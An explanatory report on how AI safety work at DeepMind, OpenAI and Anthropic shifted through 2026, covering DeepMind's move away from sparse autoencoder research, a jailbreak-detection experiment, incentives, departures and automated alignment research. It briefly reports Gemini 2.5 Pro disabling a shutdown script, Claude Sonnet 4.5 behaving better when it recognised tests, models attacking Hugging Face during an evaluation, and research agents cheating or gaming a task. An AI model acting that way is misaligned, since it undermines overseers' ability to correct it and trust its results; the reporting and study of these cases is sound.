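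The team runs the tests but cannot veto a launch, and Shah described its role as advisory. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells Dragan, who can recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both. Dragan had by then become co-lead of Gemini post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. This gives the safety team an ally with influence over the product, but it also means Shah's warnings go through someone responsible for finishing the model. OpenAI moved to a similar arrangement in July 2026, when DeepMind already had one.

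### Changes in 2026

The team's clearest shift is towards training methods for current models. It used to avoid working on Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think today's models are probably similar to the ones that will speed up AI research, so methods that improve Gemini may carry over. They also want to be ready in case that speed-up comes very soon. One Deep Alignment project traced much of Gemini's safety to the stage in which it learns from example answers. Another trains models on specially written documents to try to instil good principles.

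In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) admit that their focus on future systems probably made them late to useful work on present ones. They expect the team to devote a growing share of its effort to putting research into practice, mainly through Deep Alignment and control, and list stress testing as another new area. The team is continuing its longer-term work on overseeing very powerful systems. The Amplified Oversight group devotes most of its effort to unpublished experiments with debate.

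In August, Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer and chief AI architect, took over the running of the company from Demis Hassabis, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Google was also concentrating its AI leadership in California and that some London staff were leaving. The AGI safety team has historically worked mainly from London, though it has been expanding in the San Francisco Bay Area. The shift to California could leave many of its researchers further from the people who decide on launches, but there is no public evidence yet that it has changed their work.

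In September two researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned over safety concerns. Chughtai warned that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research, and Engels warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). Engels had worked on the AGI safety team, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

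The largest known change in staffing happened outside Shah's team. Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) reports that the responsibility team, roughly 90 people who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, was due to join Google's global affairs organisation in early September. The team therefore includes at least some evaluators, and it may include some of the partner teams that contribute to the framework's risk assessments. If half of its members test models, that group is about as large as the whole AGI safety team was in late 2025. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the move will compromise the team's access. Evaluators need early access to a model for their findings to affect its training, and that access may be harder to get once they work in another part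 of Google.

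## Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to cut sparse autoencoder research

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), said they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". On a practical safety task, SAEs had done worse than linear probes, which are much simpler and need much less compute. The researchers published their reasons and most of the results, so outsiders can check the argument. They didn't say how many people changed projects.

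### How an SAE differs from a probe

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a model's internal activity, a list of numbers x, into a list of feature strengths z. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version, which in plain notation is:

z = f(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

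loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The W terms are tables of weights and the b terms are constants. Training adjusts all of them to make the average loss small. The function f sets weak features to zero. The first part of the loss is the squared error between the original activity and the rebuilt version, x̂. The second part is the sum of the feature strengths times λ, so a larger λ pushes the SAE to use fewer features.

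A linear probe works directly on x:

score = w · x + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. In the simplest version, a score above zero means the property is present.

Suppose x is two numbers, 3 and 0.2, and the SAE has one feature for each. With λ at 0.5, using both features reproduces x exactly, but the penalty is 0.5 × 3.2, so the loss is 1.6. Using only the first feature reproduces x as 3 and 0. The error is 0.2², or 0.04, and the penalty is 1.5, for a loss of 1.54. Training therefore favours leaving out the second number.

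If the second number indicates harmful intent, a probe might give the two numbers weights of 0 and 10 and add a constant of −1. On the original activity, it scores 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1 and flags the request. The SAE's copy has 0 as its second number, so the probe scores −1 and lets the request through, even though the copy is about 99.6% accurate by squared size.

### A year of better autoencoders

Real SAEs have far more features than x has numbers. In 2024 DeepMind's team designed new versions, including one called JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero when its value is below that threshold. The team trained these SAEs with a penalty on the number of active features rather than on their total strength.

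In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of SAEs for two sizes of its open model Gemma 2. It compared the SAEs to a microscope for looking inside a language model. Few outside researchers could have afforded to train so many themselves.

The team judged a new SAE design by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activity with a given number of features. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so this was a substitute for checking whether the features were right. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later doubted that the substitute was useful. "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024," he said in a December 2025 talk (Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team could tell which design had less error, but not how much error was acceptable or what a more accurate SAE would let anyone do.

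According to his profile at MATS, a research training programme where he supervises, Neel Nanda began to grow more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability in mid-2024, around the time of the Gemma Scope release. This was before the March 2025 announcement.

### The test on harmful requests

In the March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe looking for a practical task on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. A request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model agreed to help.

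The researchers expected SAE-based detectors to do well on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. An ordinary probe can use all of the model's activations, so it may pick up irrelevant patterns in the training data, such as a difference in punctuation. A detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to do that.

To build the training data, the researchers combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. They disguised some harmful requests with four jailbreaks, including role-play instructions and a string of characters designed to break a model's defences. They also turned some dangerous-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The result was 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind.

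A third set of 3,850 examples was "out of distribution", meaning that it differed systematically from the training data. It came from other datasets and included two new jailbreaks and new harmless variations, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The researchers ran the examples through the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 and recorded its activity at layer 20. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

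| Detector | On familiar data | On new datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the full activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Failed to fit the training data | Below the full probe, though close in some cases after extra training |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the full probe |
| Linear probe on the original SAE's copy of the activity | Within 0.002 of the full probe | 0.048 below the full probe |

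The ordinary probe was almost perfect even on new jailbreaks, which surprised the team. The SAE detectors with several features fit the training data well but performed less well on new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Choosing the features another way had little effect.

The last row comes closest to the two-number example. This probe could use everything in the SAE's copy, not just a few features, but it still fell further behind on new data. The SAE had evidently lost some information about harmful intent. The loss hardly showed on familiar data, where the gap was about a twenty-fifth as large.

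Smith and colleagues also checked whether their SAEs were unsuitable. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on general text, so the team trained some on chat data. Further training an existing SAE worked about as well as starting from scratch and closed roughly half of the gap to the ordinary probe. Several other variations made no clear difference, though the team thought its measurements might be too noisy to detect a small one.

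#### What the SAEs did well

SAEs helped the researchers find a flaw in their data before the main comparison began. One of the features that best separated the harmful and harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. Any detector could have scored well by detecting question marks, so they cleaned up this and other formatting differences.

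That made the comparison a little unfair to SAEs, because the ordinary probe also benefited from the cleaner data. Without the clean-up, the probe might have learned to look for question marks and done worse on the new examples. But an SAE may not have been necessary to find the faults in the data. In a separate study, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by looking at the passages of text that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly.

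### From a bad result to a decision

The team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with very difficult problems later, "they should enable us to do something new today". To deserve more work, SAEs had to beat a well-made simple method on a useful task, or come close while working in a different way. The task also had to matter to people with no interest in SAEs, which ruled out scores for how well an SAE copied a model's activity.

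Such a rule can reject a promising method too early. An immature technique may lose to an established one and overtake it later, and one badly chosen task says little about the others. The researchers acknowledged both problems. They called their own result "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and based the decision on a wider set of findings:

- Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE detectors with ordinary probes on many datasets. The SAEs won only rarely, mainly when many of the labels were wrong or perhaps when there was little data.
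- Apollo Research found that ordinary probes beat SAEs at detecting deceptive behaviour.
- Farrell and colleagues had poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model.
- Wu and colleagues had poor results when they used them to steer a model's behaviour.

These results weren't all independent of DeepMind. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two of the five people who wrote the Kantamneni study, also wrote the March 2025 post. Researchers at Anthropic did find a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse related to biology, when their detector used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. DeepMind's team tried the same approach on its own task and gained little. The team thought Gemma might already gather the relevant information at the end of the user's message, which would explain why searching the whole prompt added little.

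The lack of clear successes elsewhere worried the team more than any one failure. Many researchers had worked on SAEs for more than a year, but SAEs had beaten simpler methods mostly in narrow cases, such as recognising a particular kind of computer code. Researchers were also finding more defects in SAEs. In one, called feature absorption, a feature that should respond to a general concept fails to do so when a more specific feature covers the case.

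The resulting decision was limited. The team stopped giving priority to research on understanding and improving SAEs. It kept them as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and said it might return to the research if it found an important problem it could solve or if others fixed the main defects. It also thought that other groups should continue, but should study why SAEs fail at useful tasks instead of competing for slightly better reconstruction scores. Interpretability remained one of the main areas of DeepMind's AGI safety team, and the researchers planned to move to three other subjects within it:

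- model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find out what changed;
- models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive;
- models that reason at length before they answer.

### Sam Marks's objection

Marks, an Anthropic researcher, was grateful for the experiment but thought it tested whether detectors become more reliable when they rely on a few sensible concepts, rather than how good SAEs are. He argued that even if an SAE broke a model's activity into human concepts perfectly and missed nothing, a detector using only a few of those concepts might still do no better on new jailbreaks than an ordinary probe. If relying on a few concepts doesn't make detectors more reliable, that is a limit on what interpretability can do for this task, and it isn't specific to SAEs.

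Marks was answering Nanda, who had written that researchers originally hoped SAEs would discover concepts nobody had thought of, represent each concept clearly, and cover everything in the model. Nanda thought an SAE that did the last two should have done better on this test. He replied to Marks that members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the test, and that he had changed his own mind because of the whole set of results. He thought SAEs had to be useful for tasks people cared about, such as detecting harmful intent.

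A commenter raised a related problem. The experiment looked inside the model for harmful intent as humans define it, but the model might use a slightly different concept. An SAE could represent the model's concept perfectly and still perform worse than a probe that had learned the human one from labels. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse.

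Marks is right about the detectors that used only a few features. Smith and colleagues themselves wrote that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have performed best. Marks's objection applies less well to the probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction, which didn't depend on choosing a few features and still did worse on new data. A complete decomposition shouldn't lose the information that probe needed. But the gap was fairly small, and it doesn't show how much else the SAE missed.

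Deciding where to assign staff required less evidence than a claim about what models contain would. A manager who wants a monitor for harmful requests can choose the probe without knowing why the SAE performed worse. Marks accepted much of the practical case, but thought some of it should make people less optimistic about interpretability as a whole. He didn't count a probe as interpretability if researchers only used it to classify examples and never examined what it had learned. By that definition, a method from outside interpretability had outperformed the SAE.

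He also thought the experiment had missed a use for sparse autoencoders. Sometimes a detector relies on an unwanted clue, such as gender when it guesses a person's profession, and researchers have no data that separates the two. If they can recognise the features for gender, they can switch them off by hand. Marks had done this in earlier work, although a simple method that deleted gendered words later did well on the same task.

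Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind researchers, went further than his team's post, telling Marks that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general. He said that since the first experiments he had worked mostly on evaluations and on other uses of a model's internal activity.

### The 2026 sanity checks

The March 2025 test could not settle whether SAEs find the concepts a model actually uses. In February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data, for which they knew the correct features. They invented 3,200 features and combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these lists, configuring each with the correct number of features and the number to expect at once, which researchers don't know when they study real models.

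In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, which many researchers would consider a good sign. But three of them, including DeepMind's JumpReLU design, recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 true features (roughly 220 to 290), almost all of them among the most common. This is a serious weakness for safety work because a model might rarely use the concepts that matter most.

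The fourth design, TopK, the kind OpenAI used on GPT-4 in 2024, recovered 43%. In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered three features out of 3,200. So not every SAE design shares this failure, but even the best one missed more than half the features in the harder version.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real models, both ordinary ones and versions that had to keep each feature close to a random starting direction. The restricted versions didn't do badly on the usual tests, although they should have if those tests measure whether an SAE has found real concepts.

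| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copy | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well an AI could describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training could still turn each "near random" direction by up to about 37 degrees from where it started. When the researchers fixed the directions, the accuracy of the copy in one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so learning the directions does help. But with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck, so a good score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an SAE's features reflect how the model works.

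The study came out almost a year after DeepMind made its decision, so it played no part. But it supports the team's complaint about its own 2024 work, which had improved a score that didn't reliably show whether the features were real. Korznikov and colleagues presented their results as a criticism of how researchers test SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### The pragmatic approach

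In December 2025, DeepMind's team explained that it had given up trying to reverse engineer whole models and was asking its researchers to start from a problem that mattered for the safety of advanced AI. Since future models don't exist yet, each project also needs a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that is similar enough to the future problem to show progress. Smith's example is hiding a goal in a model and asking other researchers to find it.

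The team also adopted a rule of trying the simplest method first. Researchers should read what the model writes, change the prompt or fit a probe before building anything complicated. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether the work is making progress.

An example from Anthropic had impressed DeepMind's researchers. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the model's internal activity on one prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the two-prompt calculation. DeepMind's researchers noted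 that the subtraction might itself have made the model behave badly, but they didn't think it had.

Their own investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro had seemed to protect itself from being shut down was simpler still. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script when it learned, while working through maths problems, that it would be switched off before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that unclear instructions were the cause, without needing to look at its internal activity. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

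One reader reasonably objected to this approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, and that a focus on results within ten years would discourage important discoveries. The team conceded that this might be true and said its members disagreed about how much open-ended research to do, but it still thought the field did too much. In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda said the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, because he saw no way to understand models deeply and reliably before companies deployed very powerful ones.

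Not all researchers elsewhere have followed DeepMind. Anthropic continued to use SAEs in its audits, and some of its researchers later went back to studying individual neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current approaches.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, nine months after it stopped prioritizing SAE research, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest known collection of SAEs. The collection covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, related tools that help researchers trace how one step of a model's computation leads to the next. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that basic research on such tools was no longer a priority, but says the team hoped others would find the collection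 useful.

The two decisions are compatible. The release mostly applied known methods on a larger scale, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a response to a surge of outside work that used SAEs. The release also included improvements from the earlier research. The March 2025 post had described a way to discourage features that respond to a large share of text and are often hard to interpret, and the new SAEs used a penalty with the same purpose.

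Still, building the collection took skilled people. The technical paper has six authors, all of whom had signed the March 2025 post. A list of DeepMind's SAE staff based on publications from late 2025 would have included much the same names as before the cut.

### Where the researchers were in 2026

By July 2026, the team had moved "most of our effort" away from SAEs, according to Shah and Farquhar. This is the company's own account, and it includes no headcount. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives an outside estimate of 30 to 60 full-time equivalents for pragmatic interpretability, but that figure covers the whole field, and the people it names include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Sam Marks.

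Author lists, though only a rough guide, suggest that most of the known SAE researchers stayed at DeepMind and changed subject. Six of the eight people who signed the March 2025 post also worked on *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026). Ordinary models write one word after another, which makes their reasoning easier to follow, and the paper examines how much of that advantage remains in a model that drafts and revises many words at once.

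At least one, Conmy, also changed the kind of safety work he did. He wrote on his website in 2026 that he now worked on training Gemini to be better aligned and had previously done interpretability research. The team has since lost newer members too. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, two of the three main contributors to the DiffusionGemma study, were the researchers who resigned over safety concerns in September.

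The interpretability team was also doing research on training. In one project, it took early versions of two Gemini models that had learned only to predict text and gave them one more stage of training, in which they learned to imitate example answers. It then compared them with the finished models, which had gone through further stages. The two groups scored about the same on tests of alignment, refusals and cheating, and on a sample of 50,000 anonymised user prompts. Google DeepMind concluded that the imitation stage was a good stage at which to improve Gemini's safety, but warned that this might not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

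None of that work required examining a model's internals. The interpretability team published it as one of its research updates, while Shah and Farquhar list it under Deep Alignment. Engels lists a follow-up in the same series, on filtering bad examples out of the training data.

The team had announced this wider scope in December 2025. Work would now qualify if it either used a model's internal activity or tried to explain its behaviour, whereas before it had to do both. A probe that blocks misuse qualifies, and so does an investigation that consists of reading what a model wrote. DeepMind's interpretability team could therefore have stayed the same size after 2025 while far fewer of its members did interpretability in the narrower sense of explaining behaviour from internal computations.

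## What moves staff between the three kinds of work

Google DeepMind published its reasons for moving researchers off sparse autoencoders, which had performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Companies rarely explain such moves, so outsiders have to infer the cause of most other changes from how much money each kind of work brings in, what work is required for launches and by law, who has joined or left, and how much research AI agents now do.

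### Commercial incentives

Commercial pressure favours safety work that also helps to sell a model. Delaney and colleagues looked at three ways safety research can benefit a company: making models more useful, improving the company's reputation and helping it comply with regulation. They left out the values of founders and staff because it was unclear how these would affect which research a company chose. They also thought companies might become more driven by profit as the sums involved grew.

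Feedback training does well on all three counts. RLHF makes models more helpful, and the benefits come quickly. It also makes a chatbot less likely to insult users or produce text that breaks the law. Newer methods in the same category offer much less. In iterated distillation and amplification, for example, a person works with many copies of a model, and developers then train a stronger model to imitate the group. That method and debate were far from use in products, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on RLHF. A company could therefore expand its feedback-training staff while doing less work on scalable oversight.

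Regulation and reputation are the main incentives for companies to employ evaluators. Good test results help a company argue that its model is safe, though a failed test can harm its image. Governments also increasingly want such results. But a company that designs its own tests can fit them to the way it works or make them easy to pass. Hiring outside testers only partly solves this, because testers who depend on the company for business also have a reason to be lenient. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to employ evaluators than to make the tests strict.

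Interpretability has the weakest commercial case of the three. Most customers never notice it, though it impresses technical recruits. A company that understands its models better might design better ones, but nobody can predict the improvement. A company that can explain its models' decisions would do well under laws that require explanations, but progress on interpretability might also encourage governments to pass such laws. Anthropic's heavy early investment therefore probably owes more to its founders' interests than to commercial incentives.

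In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues made tentative predictions from this analysis. The right-hand column below is based on the companies' later publications and team descriptions.

| Kind of research | Prediction in 2024 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Some growth if outsiders showed that it worked | DeepMind had a named area for it, and OpenAI had built a tool to track and stop AI workloads |
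| Power-seeking | More work if models began to show it | Anthropic and DeepMind had investigated models that sabotaged work or resisted shutdown |
| Research assisted by AI | Significant growth | Anthropic's agents were proposing and testing training methods |
| Deliberately flawed models | Little growth, except perhaps at Anthropic | DeepMind's interpretability team had also taken up the subject |
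| Risks from several AIs interacting | Little growth | DeepMind's AGI safety team had no named area for it |
| Fundamentally safer kinds of AI | Little growth | None of the three companies was known to have a team for it |

Most of these predictions held up, but that only modestly supports commercial incentives as a cause, because two of the changes did not require a new commercial motive. Delaney and colleagues expected more work on power-seeking because models would become capable of it, and AI-assisted research also grew because models improved.

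The prediction about research on deliberately flawed models was less accurate. Delaney and colleagues thought this research might alarm the public and increase a company's legal risk, since a court could find the company negligent if it had already shown how its models might fail. But Anthropic now uses its experience with deliberately bad training to argue that its models are safe.

Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' growing focus on alignment and pre-release testing to commercial incentives and to a philosophy of existential risk in which the model itself is the main danger. Either cause would lead to more work on training and evaluations, so their count of papers can't show which mattered more.

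Commercial pressure may explain OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026, though the evidence is circumstantial. According to The Next Web, Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. The company was also expecting to go public, and it described the change to its Preparedness team as streamlining. Such pressure should favour safety staff whose work goes into the next product over those whose research may take years. But Mark Chen told staff that the wider reorganisation was happening because models were coming out faster.

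### Faster releases

Each new model needs its own tests, which depend on how people will use it. A model with internet access can do more harm than one without, so it needs different and probably stricter tests. Delaney and colleagues also suggest testing advanced models at several points during training, before release and afterwards, because people keep finding new ways to misuse them.

The amount of testing can grow much faster than the number of models. A company that releases two models a year and tests each at three stages must run six rounds of tests. If it releases six models a year and tests each with and without internet access at all three stages, it must run 36.

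Anthropic released models three times in ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, so it almost certainly needed more evaluations. It is less certain that it hired more evaluators, because a company can instead automate its tests, reuse old results (as DeepMind sometimes does), or test less (as OpenAI reportedly did in 2025).

Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness at about $550,000 a year. The advertisement shows that OpenAI was willing to pay for someone senior to lead its evaluations, but not how many people it wanted to work on them.

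Accidents during evaluations can create work for several kinds of staff besides evaluators. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed three responses: securing its research environments, expanding the monitoring of models' written reasoning and advancing alignment research. The first two are safeguards, and the third mainly concerns training.

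### New laws

Since 2025, governments have begun to require some of what AI companies previously did voluntarily. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues noted that the European Union's AI Act required evaluations of general-purpose models but left the details open. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, filled in many of those details. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed.

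| Rules | Start | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Legal duties under the AI Act began in August 2025 | A safety framework, model evaluations, a report to regulators on each model, outside evaluators in many cases, and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, a public report with each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
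| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

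None of these laws sets how many evaluators a company must employ. The EU code comes closest, because it calls for evaluation teams to have adequate staff, time and computing power. The American laws mainly require documents, incident reports and audits.

These duties probably draw staff towards evaluations. A company has to describe how it assesses severe risks, and it can say little without test results. Auditors will also want orderly records, which someone has to keep. Meeting a 72-hour deadline requires people who can quickly work out what a model did, which creates work for monitoring staff and perhaps for interpretability researchers who investigate suspicious behaviour.

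Little direct evidence supports this inference. None of the three companies is known to have said that a law caused it to hire evaluators. All three had published safety frameworks by 2024, before any of these rules applied. Some of the new work may go to lawyers and policy staff rather than to evaluators. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, so any influence so far can only have come from companies preparing for them.

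### People who change companies

Researchers take their skills and plans with them when they move. Delaney and colleagues note that after Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said he would continue research on AI-assisted safety at Anthropic. Two years later, Anthropic published work in which AI agents studied weak-to-strong training, the subject of his OpenAI team's first paper.

Leike probably influenced that choice, but Anthropic had listed scaling supervision among its favoured research directions in 2023, before he arrived. That plan may have attracted him, and his move may also have strengthened it.

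John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. He left early in 2025, too soon to have much lasting effect on how Anthropic divided its staff. Both men added to Anthropic's expertise in training methods. Jeffrey Wu, an interpretability researcher, probably also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness at OpenAI. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. OpenAI had advertised the job before it announced his appointment, so the company decided what work it wanted and then found someone to lead it. OpenAI continued its evaluations through every change of leader at Preparedness.

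These examples suggest that individuals influence staffing less in evaluations than in interpretability. A company that is about to release a model needs someone to test it, whoever leads the team. Interpretability has fewer deadlines and less commercial support, so it depends more on people who believe in it. Chris Olah's work was part of the reason for Anthropic's founding commitment to interpretability, while Neel Nanda's doubts at DeepMind began months before his team moved away from sparse autoencoders. DeepMind also lets many safety researchers choose their own projects, which gives individual interests more influence. But this comparison relies on a few prominent people, and outsiders mostly can't see the moves of less senior staff.

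#### Leaving the industry

Some researchers have left frontier AI altogether. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the AI race, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such powerful AI.

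Coxon worked on pretraining and wasn't on the safety staff, so his resignation didn't change how that staff is divided, though it might influence colleagues who work on safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best.

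On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledged that staff there have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that their safety work wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company must win because its rivals would behave worse.

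Bengio also had jobs to offer at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to that work. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected AI companies to neglect this kind of research and thought it might need money from governments or charities.

If many safety researchers followed Bengio's advice, interpretability and long-term alignment research would probably lose more staff than evaluations. Companies would have to replace their evaluators to keep releasing models, but could leave a long-term research post empty for years. There is no count yet of people who left because of his letter. The clearest recent loss to one kind of work came before the letter, when the interpretability researchers Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai resigned from DeepMind.

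### Automation

Headcount becomes less informative as AI agents do more of the work. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. As recently as June 2026, its agents did less total work than its people. The 3.1 figure covers all of OpenAI's research, so it can't show how much agents do for safety teams.

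At that rate, a team of 20 people would also log 62 agent-workdays in a day. If agents couldn't do the work of a 40-person team, that team would log none, yet a staff count would make it look twice as large. Adding agent-workdays to people's workdays wouldn't give a sound total either, because an agent-workday may be worth much more or less than a person's day.

OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of token use consume more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that is more than $1.75 million, over three times the highest base salary Anthropic advertises for interpretability researchers. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its prices, but it may still spend more on AI for its heaviest users than on their pay.

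#### What the agents have done

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April study of weak-to-strong training. Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a perfectly supervised student. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, sharing code and results, and recovered 97%. Their 800 hours of research cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

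The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had evidently found some methods that depended on the small models and datasets they practised on.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader test in which agents tried to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested it. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, and their best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

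On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for methods from six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

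A test on a larger model is more relevant to staffing. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its usual alignment training. Using a training set of just over 2,000 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This suggests that agents could soon do some of the work that staff now do before a release, but Anthropic hadn't tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

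#### Which work is easiest to automate

AI agents do best when they can use a score to check whether they have succeeded. Anthropic chose to work on failures such as deception and jailbreaks partly because public tests for them already existed. It also considered this work comparatively safe to automate, since fixes can be checked against a benchmark. On harder problems, such as supervising models on tasks people can't judge, an agent could make mistakes that its human supervisors would miss.

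That favours training methods, or at least the work of fixing faults researchers can already measure. The agents have been less original. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own honest answers. The agents improved it by adjusting the model's internal activity to produce cleaner examples. That adjustment comes partly from interpretability research, so automation also makes training methods and interpretability harder to separate.

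Only some evaluation work is easy to automate. Agents can write scenarios, run them thousands of times and sort the transcripts, but people still have to decide whether a test measures the right thing and check whether the agents cheated. In the August study, a monitoring model found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student model to choose that answer.

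Interpretability is difficult for a similar reason. A model can quickly describe millions of features, but researchers have no list of correct descriptions to check its descriptions against. Anthropic still checks its automatic descriptions with other methods.

Anthropic thinks checking results could replace coming up with ideas as the main limit on alignment research. If that happens, companies may need fewer people to develop training fixes and more to design tests and inspect what agents have done. None of the three companies has published staffing figures that would show whether this shift has begun.

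#### Computing power

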